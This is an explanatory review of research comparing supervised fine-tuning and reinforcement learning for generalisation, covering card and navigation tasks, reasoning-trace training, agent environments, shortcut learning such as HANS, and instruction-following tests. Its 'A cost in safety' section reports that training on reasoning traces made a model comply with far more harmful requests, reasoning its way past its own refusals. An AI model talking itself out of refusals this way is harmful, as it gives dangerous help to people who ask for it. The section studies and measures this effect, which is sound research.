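Chu and colleagues used two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, a card game, the model sees four cards and must write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule, so the model had the information it needed to follow it.

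In the navigation task, the model follows written instructions through city streets and chooses an action at each step. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks came in a text-only version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that accepts images and text. After a first round of SFT, they continued training from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with either more SFT or RL. In RL, the model could try each problem several times and received the checker's comments on its earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

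| Test under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them all. Most of the difference comes from SFT's losses, because RL's gains were modest. On the card game, the RL model still solved only about one game in seven. In navigation, the SFT model fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions, which were never right in the test. Chu and colleagues report a similar failure on the card game when they applied RL to a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT. The model kept using the training rule, and RL could not correct this.

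RL also did better than SFT when the tasks looked different from those in training. Training with RL on black suits raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training with RL on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

The card game with images is a weaker test of transfer than it seems, because SFT did poorly there even under the training rule. Ten more runs with other settings did not fix this. The SFT model got worse at reading the cards as training went on. Chu and colleagues suspect that training fitted the model mostly to the many words of reasoning in each example and too little to the few that name the cards.

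RL raised success under the new card rule by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 points with a single attempt. Every RL run on the card game failed without the first round of SFT, because the untuned model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could extract no answer, so there was nothing to reward.

These experiments are good evidence that narrow SFT can make a model ignore a changed instruction. But each test task is a training task with one rule or visual feature changed, so the experiments don't measure whether training on cards helps or harms performance on a different family of tasks, such as programming.

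### One pass through the data, or eight

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other abilities. They also found that SFT transferred poorly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such results came from stopping training too early.

The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter base model, and trained it on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, each with a long reasoning trace, meaning the exploratory working before the final explanation. A program discarded solutions with wrong final answers but did not check the reasoning, so "verified" traces can still contain bad steps.

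Training for one epoch (a single pass through the data) reproduced the earlier finding. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 77.8% to 90.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 44.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model for eight epochs of 80 steps each and tested it along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except for the last row.

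| | Base model | 20 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps | 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 68.4 |
| Average length of a science answer, in tokens | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 14,100 | 9,000 |

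Every score dips and then recovers, but at different speeds. After one epoch, mathematics is well above its starting level, while instruction following is still 6 points below its own and takes about four epochs to recover. SFT on mathematics therefore appears to harm instruction following if the model is tested only after the first epoch, but to help it if the model is tested after the eighth.

The last row explains part of the dip. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so with an average of 23,300, many answers probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. In one example, the model after 40 training steps repeatedly writes that it is stuck on a geometry problem, then runs out of space. At this stage it has learned to write long answers but not to finish them, and its knowledge of science may be intact. Answer length also makes the final gain harder to interpret. The trained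 model writes nine times as much as the base model before answering a science question, so some of the 22 points may come from reasoning for longer with knowledge the base model already had.

Ren and colleagues' results help show whether one epoch was too few because the model needed more updates or because it needed to see the same examples again. They compared two runs with 640 updates and 32 examples per update. One run went through about 2,500 examples eight times, and the other went through about 20,000 examples once. The run that repeated examples scored much higher, with 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The main run, which repeated all 20,000 examples eight times, did better still, but it used eight times as many examples per update. Its advantage could therefore come from more computation as well as more varied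 problems.

Longer training can still cause ordinary overfitting, though it set in much later than one epoch. With sixteen epochs and a doubled learning rate (the size of each update) that was not reduced over time, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

### What the examples contain

Training for eight epochs helps only if the examples are good. Ren and colleagues repeated the run with three other datasets of about the same size. The first kept the same problems and final explanations but removed the exploratory reasoning. The second, NuminaMath, had human-written solutions to the same problems, which were usually short, uneven in quality, and sometimes missing steps. The third had long reasoning traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

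| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with reasoning traces | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final explanations only | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with reasoning traces | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the same base model scored 44.1% before this training, 63.3% after training on the checked traces, and 38.4% after training on NuminaMath. The paper's appendix gives the base score as 41.8%, which doesn't change the direction of either result. The fall with NuminaMath is 3 to 6 points, depending on which base score is used, and could be chance because the test has only 198 questions. The falls of 17 points in programming and 11 in instruction following are less likely to be chance.

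Training on NuminaMath also made the model worse at mathematics, as well as at other tasks. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain this, since a model that had only memorised its training subject would still do well at it. When studies that use such data report that SFT doesn't generalise, the cause may be poor examples. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap in results between NuminaMath and the final explanations to quality. This is likely but not certain, because the explanations came from a model in the same family as the student, and their style was probably easier for it to learn than a human's.

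Countdown is nearly the same puzzle as the card game, but SFT had different effects in the two experiments. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the card game left the model unable to handle a new value for the jack, whereas SFT on Countdown raised accuracy by 9 points in science and almost 14 in mathematics. Countdown contains no graduate-level science, so the model must have learned something else from it, such as trying a path, checking it and going back. The experiments used different starting models and tests, and the Countdown experiment didn't change the puzzle's rules. Still, Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and this seems the most likely reason for the difference.

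Training on programming also transferred to other subjects. When Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on programming traces, it scored 95.7% on MATH500 and 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, almost exactly the same as after training on mathematics traces. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 66.9%, nearly 12 points more than after training on mathematics, so training on the tested subject still helped.

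### Weak models copy the length

The benefit also depends on the model being trained. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the same mathematics traces for eight epochs each. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training.

| Parameters | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per science answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 28,200 |
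| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 9,000 |

The smallest model became worse even at mathematics. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then rechecked the same three numbers dozens of times until it ran out of space. It had learned to check its work but not to decide when a check was done. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, still rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

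A good part of the 4-billion-parameter model's 23-point gain in science probably came from learning the answer format, because it started at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Programming is a better guide because guessing doesn't help there. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained only 4 and 2 points in programming, while the largest model gained almost 18.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether training carries over. InternLM2.5-20B, a base model from another developer, has more parameters than the largest Qwen model in the table but starts out much weaker at mathematics. Training on Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model can reuse a general procedure such as backtracking in a subject only if it already knows enough about that subject.

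Instruction following transferred least reliably. It ended below its starting level in InternLM2.5-20B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and fell from 55.2% to 42.3% in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Only some models recovered to above the base model's level on IFEval, while more of them improved at scientific reasoning.

### A cost in safety

The same training that improved the models' performance in science and programming also made them comply more often with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests, compared with 23.3% after training on final explanations and 53.7% after training on reasoning traces.

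The two training sets contain the same problems and final solutions, so the difference can't come from the mathematics. Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, it tended to start with a warning, produce reasoning that justified the request, for example as educational, and then answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

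A simple detector of self-persuading phrases supports this account. It flagged 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on explanations and 67.3% after training on traces. Across checkpoints of the trace-training run, the flagged share rose and fell almost exactly with compliance. However, the detector flags any response with more than two such phrases, so longer reasoning has more chances to trigger it. The rise in compliance is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the detector.

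### Agents in unfamiliar environments

The evidence so far against the slogan concerns its claim about SFT. Research on agents has put its other claim, that RL generalises, to a hard test. Agents are models that take a series of actions and see the result of each one before choosing the next. An agent that moves to a new environment faces new goals, new kinds of feedback and new permitted actions all at once, which is a much larger change than a new value for the jack.

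Both of the studies below used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of RL for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, GRPO gives it the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

and makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. RL therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which is also why it failed on the card game without prior SFT.

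In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft, ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

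| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others. Much of that smaller gain came from BabyAI, where scores rose by about 11 points after training elsewhere. In the other four environments, training elsewhere raised scores by less than 2 points on average.

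Results for individual pairs of training and test environments varied widely around the average. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. Both tasks involve searching, and in an example from Xi and colleagues, the trained agent searched for a product's key details, whereas the original agent pasted the whole request into the search bar. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18 points. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and RL rewarded the agent for using this shortcut. Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to rely on the list and then chose invalid actions where there wasn't one.

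In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model that its developers had already tuned. Their four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so RL had nothing to reward there. They therefore first trained it with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained separate copies of this version with RL, each in one environment, and tested each copy in the other three. All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by about 4 points on average from starting levels between 14% and 38%.

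Some of these drops reflect the loss of what the model learned in SFT more than a failure to transfer, because the SFT had covered three of the four environments. On Sokoban, the one it left out, the score fell from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%, depending on the training environment. A second version of the model had no SFT on these environments and only a short period of RL in WebShop. Its Sokoban score barely changed after further RL in WebShop or ALFWorld, but its scores on the other tests dropped steeply. For example, its ALFWorld score fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after RL in WebShop. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, ALFWorld fell by only 2 points after RL in WebShop, so the size of the drop depends on the model and the set-up as well as the environments.

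Liu and colleagues also found that training in Sokoban and SciWorld did the least harm to performance in other environments, and training in ALFWorld did the most, although SciWorld is far more like ALFWorld than like Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suggest that agents generalise better after training where descriptions are long and tasks need extended planning. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit the ranking, so they tested the effect of longer descriptions by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. This raised overall performance in the other environments for all six combinations of starting model and training environment that they tried, but in 14 of the 15 individual tests the score was still lower than before RL.

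Neither study trained a comparison model on the same environments with SFT alone, so they can't show whether RL or SFT transfers better between environments. They do show that RL by itself doesn't guarantee transfer, even when the model succeeds more than 80% of the time in its training environment.

### With the same base model and problems

Ren and colleagues made one direct comparison of the two methods that did not involve games or agents. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, using the same mathematics problems, answer-length limit, number of problems per update and total of 640 updates as in their SFT runs. The GRPO column shows results for the reward scheme, of the two they tried, that did better on most reasoning tests.

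| | Base model | SFT on reasoning traces | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 86.6 |
| AIME24 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.9 |

SFT came out ahead on science and programming as well as on mathematics. If reinforcement learning always carried over to new tasks better, SFT should have won only on mathematics. On IFEval, however, the other reward scheme reached 69.7%, slightly above SFT.

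A defender of RL could argue that SFT gained more everywhere only because it learned more, and that a fair comparison would divide each model's gain on other tasks by its gain on the kind of task it was trained on. Which method that ratio favors depends on the test used to measure the gain on the trained task. For each point gained on MATH500, SFT gained 1.02 points in programming and GRPO gained 0.74. For each point gained on AIME24, SFT gained 0.34 and GRPO gained 1.30. Anyone who claims that one method "transfers better" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the final score or the ratio.

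The two methods also learned from different information. SFT used complete solutions written by a stronger model, while GRPO used only whether the model's own answers were right. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation differed too, and that GRPO is sensitive to the design of its rewards. A rise of 5 points on AIME24 is small for 640 updates, so the RL run may have been as far from its potential as SFT was after one epoch, which is the problem Ren and colleagues see in earlier tests of SFT.

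RL may also be partly responsible for the good SFT data. Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the teacher with DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through RL. The student was trained with SFT, but it imitated the reasoning of a model trained with RL. In such cases the two methods are stages of one process, and it is hard to say which of them produced the transfer.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. With the same starting checkpoint and equal computation, a model trained by SFT on short solutions kept applying the training rule when the rule changed, while a model trained by RL did not. For broader reasoning, the quality of the examples, the length of training and the strength of the base model each changed the outcome by more than the 12 points that separate SFT from GRPO on GPQA-Diamond. A developer who has a capable base model and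 checked examples of reasoning from a stronger model has good reason to try SFT first, and to test afterwards whether the model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. Without such examples, RL is the natural alternative if the model already succeeds some of the time.

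## Has the model learned the task, or a shortcut that fits the training tasks?

A model can reach the right answer in more than one way, and neither SFT nor RL directly tests which rule it used. A shortcut relies on some feature of the training tasks, so scores stay high until the model is given a task without that feature. The BabyAI agent's reliance on a list of permitted actions, described above, is an example.

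### Why training data can't tell two rules apart

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in other places.

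Training looks for a rule $f$ with a low average loss on the $N$ training examples,

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is larger the further an output is from the right answer. Two rules $f$ and $g$ that give the same output on every training input have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Test examples from the same source hardly help. If both sets come from a distribution $P$, then

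$$\big|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_P(g)\big| \le P\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big),$$

and the right-hand side is zero as long as stars and moons keep to their corners. Only a test with a distribution shift can separate the rules. Geirhos and colleagues build their definition on this: a shortcut succeeds on the training data and on new data from the same distribution but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Most photographs of cows show grass, however many photographs there are.

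The rule the network learns then depends on something other than the data, such as the network's design. A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters to every part of a picture.

In most real datasets a few examples contradict the shortcut, so whether the model learns it also depends on how often the cue works and how easily the network can detect it. An easily detected cue lowers the loss on most examples early in training. Those examples then change the parameters very little, and there may be too few counterexamples to make the model learn a harder rule.

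### Word overlap in place of implication

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found a shortcut of this kind in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

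The models had learned from MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right without learning grammar, by using another shortcut that treats such a negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, about 5% of the total, that neither shortcut gets right.

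The researchers built a test set called HANS to find out which rule the models used. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. They kept the sentences plausible and chose verbs that appeared often enough in the training data, so that strange content or vocabulary would not explain a failure.

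After fine-tuning on MNLI, Google's language model BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. It scored only 16% on the HANS pairs where all the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT was applying the wrong rule fairly consistently. It was never right when a pair swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Word overlap is just as strong a cue when it misleads, so a shortcut like this can keep confidence high while accuracy falls.

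BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also reduced the failure. Much of the failure therefore came from the original training data, which rarely required grammar.

Chance also affects which rule a model learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary MNLI test. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. A single training run is therefore poor evidence of whether a dataset or training method produces a shortcut.

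Later work suggests that this weakness can be reduced. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) tested models on HANS and similar tests for paraphrases and reading comprehension, and found that larger models and longer training helped. Ren and colleagues later found a similar benefit from longer training on reasoning, where eight passes through good data transferred far better than one.

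### Do instruction-tuned models use their instructions?

The shortcut in HANS applies to one task, but a model fine-tuned on hundreds of tasks could learn a shortcut that works across them, such as picking a plausible answer from the allowed options while ignoring the instruction. Its scores on unseen task families would then rise even though it hadn't learned to follow instructions.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing information from the instructions. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters in the same way as Tk-Instruct, using tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where each prompt contains a definition of the task and solved examples. They cut the definition down to the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and removed it entirely for tasks with free-form answers. Models trained and tested with these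 changes scored almost as well on unseen tasks as models given the full definitions.

Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. With up to 50 training examples per task, the resulting models did almost as well as models trained with correct solved examples. With 200, the correct solved examples gave a slight advantage.

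These results are weaker evidence against real learning than they first appear. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions, the prompts still contained two correct examples, which often make the task obvious. When they corrupted the example, the prompts still contained the full definition. A model that had learned to work out the task from whatever information it was given would pass both tests. They also found that misleading examples in the test prompts lowered scores, so the trained models did use examples when answering.

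The comparison with random guessing is stronger evidence of a shortcut. Before tuning, T5 gave a permitted answer on only 27% of classification questions, and 12.8% of its answers were correct. After training on just one example per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and was right 43% of the time. Random picks from the permitted answers would be right 42.6% of the time, so nearly all of the 30-point gain could have come from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which is a real improvement on guessing but only about a sixth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

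A model's failure to follow the answer format can also hide its skill at a task. T0 scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, worse than random choice, because more than a third of its answers were not among the permitted ones. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted answers, it scored 51.3%, ahead of their own model's 47.1% under the same restriction.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, changed the meaning of the instruction but kept the answers "yes" and "no". They tested models mainly on RTE, a dataset about whether one text implies another. Some prompts asked the right question, while others asked something unrelated, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about cooking fish flakes. They gave the models 4 to 256 solved examples to learn from and found no practical difference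 between proper and irrelevant prompts for any model, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, could also do the task with no solved examples. It scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper questions. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have always answered "yes" and scored 52.7%, the share of examples whose right answer is "yes". Given two texts and a yes-or-no question, T0++ apparently judged implication regardless of what the question asked.

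But the models did use their prompts to some extent. They learned much more slowly when the prompt contained only the two texts, and some misleading questions lowered their scores. The answer words mattered more than the question. For ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy after 32 examples by 22 points. T0++ was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt, which suggests that more varied tuning had made it more sensitive to what a prompt meant.

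Results for newer models are mixed. Kung and Peng repeated their experiment with LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. On classification tasks, it scored 59.2% after training with full definitions and 56.6% with stripped ones, so the definitions again added little. They also tested Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA that its developers had fine-tuned on instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. They gave it no further training, and removing the definitions lowered its score on free-form tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, so it was using them.

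The more recent model that Chu and colleagues tested mostly ignored a changed rule in its prompt after supervised fine-tuning on short solutions, but adapted better after reinforcement learning. Whether a tuned model uses its instructions therefore depends on how it was tuned, and newer models can still have this problem.

### A correct method that the model abandons

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found a different kind of failure. Their model learned the intended method and used it on problems like those in training, but often switched to a worse method on harder problems.

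Each problem gives the model a target output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several different inputs that produce this output. One function returns the difference between each digit and the next, ignoring the sign and comparing the last digit with the first. For the target "22", the inputs "20", "31" and "42" all work, because the two digits in each differ by 2.

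A model can solve such a problem by derivation or by enumeration. In derivation, the model uses the function's structure. Once it has chosen the first digit, each further digit has at most two possible values, so it has to search at most $10 \times 2^{n-1}$ combinations for an input of $n$ digits. In enumeration, the model guesses whole strings and checks each one, and there are $10^n$ possible strings. For six digits, derivation requires searching at most 320 combinations, while enumeration has a million possible strings. For ten digits, the numbers are 5,120 and ten billion.

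Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on 18 functions. The targets had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two solutions. If a problem asks for $k$ solutions and the model submits $m$, of which $c$ are correct and different from one another, its score is

$$\frac{\min(c, k)}{\max(k, m)}.$$

Submitting extra guesses therefore lowers the score. The researchers tested the model on six functions left out of training, first with the same lengths and number of solutions as in training. Three harder tests used these functions with more solutions (three to six), longer targets (six to ten digits), or both. A fourth harder test, the largest shift from training, used other functions, whose outputs differ in length from their inputs.

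On the six new functions under training conditions, accuracy was about 90%, and the model used derivation in 85% of its responses. Asking for more solutions lowered accuracy to just over 80%. On the three harder shifts, the model used derivation in less than 50% of its responses, and on the largest shift accuracy was 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing digits until it ran out of space.

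Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the responses as derivation or enumeration. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 96 of 100 responses, so labelling errors can't explain a drop of this size.

This is not a shortcut in the usual sense. BERT failed on HANS because it had learned a wrong rule that gave right answers in training. Here the model had learned a valid method that would still have worked on the harder problems if the model had applied it correctly. The switch to guessing is also not simply a limit of the base model, since the same starting model could learn to use derivation on the harder problems when its training tasks were changed.

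After the change, half of the training problems had exactly one answer. A typical function in these problems reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. The new problems are less similar than the original ones to the harder tests, which ask for several solutions. Pang and Wang found no sign that the new problems were harder than the originals. The table shows the results of the main run in per cent.

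| | Original training | With one-answer problems added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under training conditions | 91–92 | 91–92 |
| Derivation on the largest shift | 48 | 92 |
| Accuracy on the largest shift | 6 | 25 |

Two more runs with different random seeds gave similar results, and the effect also appeared with another set of functions. Adding 18 more functions with several solutions did not help, so more varied training tasks can't explain the effect.

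Pang and Wang's explanation starts from how RL distributes credit. Let $p(s_t)$ be the chance that the model will eventually answer correctly, given everything it has written up to token $t$. If the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then over a whole response of $T$ tokens

$$R - p(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)\big).$$

Each term is the progress made by one token. GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same score, but the proof shows that, averaged over many responses, each token gets credit in proportion to its own progress. A derivation step that rules out most of the remaining strings makes more progress than a wrong guess that rules out one. The difference is larger when a problem has a single answer, because a random guess is so unlikely to be right (one in a million for a six-digit string).

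The argument explains how RL can favour derivation without anyone grading the reasoning, but it doesn't by itself explain why the original model stopped using derivation on harder problems. The evidence on that question is experimental. Pang and Wang made guessing less rewarding in two other ways, by cutting the permitted response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and by forbidding certain digits in the answer. Both changes increased the use of derivation.

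They also trained a simple classifier to predict the method from the model's internal activations. With the original training, the classifier beat its baseline before the model had written any reasoning. With the mixed training, it did so only after the model had read through the function. The original model may therefore choose its method before analysing the problem. If so, the choice could depend on a shortcut, even though the method is sound.

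Restoring the use of derivation did not restore most of the accuracy. On the largest shift, the repaired model used derivation in 92% of responses but still failed on about three quarters of the task. With three one-answer problems for every ordinary one, it used derivation even more often but was less accurate overall. Its errors included wrong remainders, unfinished chains of equations and sometimes too few solutions.

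Using derivation more often also can't explain the whole gain from 6% to 25%. Even if all the original model's successes came from derivation, its derivations on the largest shift scored at most 12.5% on average ($6/0.48$). At that average, derivation in 92% of responses would contribute at most 11.5 percentage points. The added problems must also have made the derivations more successful.

The study's main analysis uses one model, which the researchers chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% under training conditions, too low to show whether a learned method transfers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, which left little to observe. We therefore don't know how often models outside this narrow range abandon a sound method.

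### Evidence that something real transfers

These results don't rule out real transfer. The 14-billion-parameter model that Ren and colleagues trained on mathematics also became much better at programming. A model can't produce a working program by choosing from a list of options, so the format explanation that fits Kung and Peng's results doesn't fit this gain. Pang and Wang's original model also solved new functions about as well as it needed to under training conditions, although those functions shared many operations with the training ones.

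Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked inside the network for the source of transfer. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, one by SFT on a larger model's solutions and the other by RL. The smaller model's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after RL but fell to 51.8% after SFT.

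Some of the other gains seem to come from better formatting. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, RL raised the smaller model's score from 20.1%, about the level of random guessing, to 50.5%. The larger base model scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after. The smaller model probably had some of the knowledge before RL but could not express it in the format the test required.

To compare the networks, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of several models with one common set of features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activation, and only a few are active at any time. For each of five question-answering tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. Let $G$ be this set of questions, and let $f_k(x)$ be the strength of feature $k$ at the end of question $x$. They gave each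 feature the score

$$\text{Score}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in G}\big[f_k^{\text{RL}}(x) - f_k^{\text{base}}(x)\big]$$

and kept those that scored above a threshold on all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

They then switched these features off in the RL models, which made 14% to 46% of the answers to the selected questions wrong again. Setting the features to a high fixed value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56%. They also tried two tests they had not used to find the features, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics). The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

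| | LogiQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Features off, RL version of the 4-billion-parameter model | −24.5 | −17.6 |
| Features off, RL version of the 7-billion-parameter model | −24.0 | −11.8 |
| Features raised, 4-billion-parameter base model | +23.3 | +28.2 |
| Features raised, 7-billion-parameter base model | +24.0 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls generalisation across tasks. Their interventions are better evidence than a correlation would be, because they show that changing the features changes the answers. But their choice of questions limits what we can conclude from the scores. The RL model starts at 100% on these questions and the base model at 0%, so no intervention could raise the RL model's score or lower the base model's.

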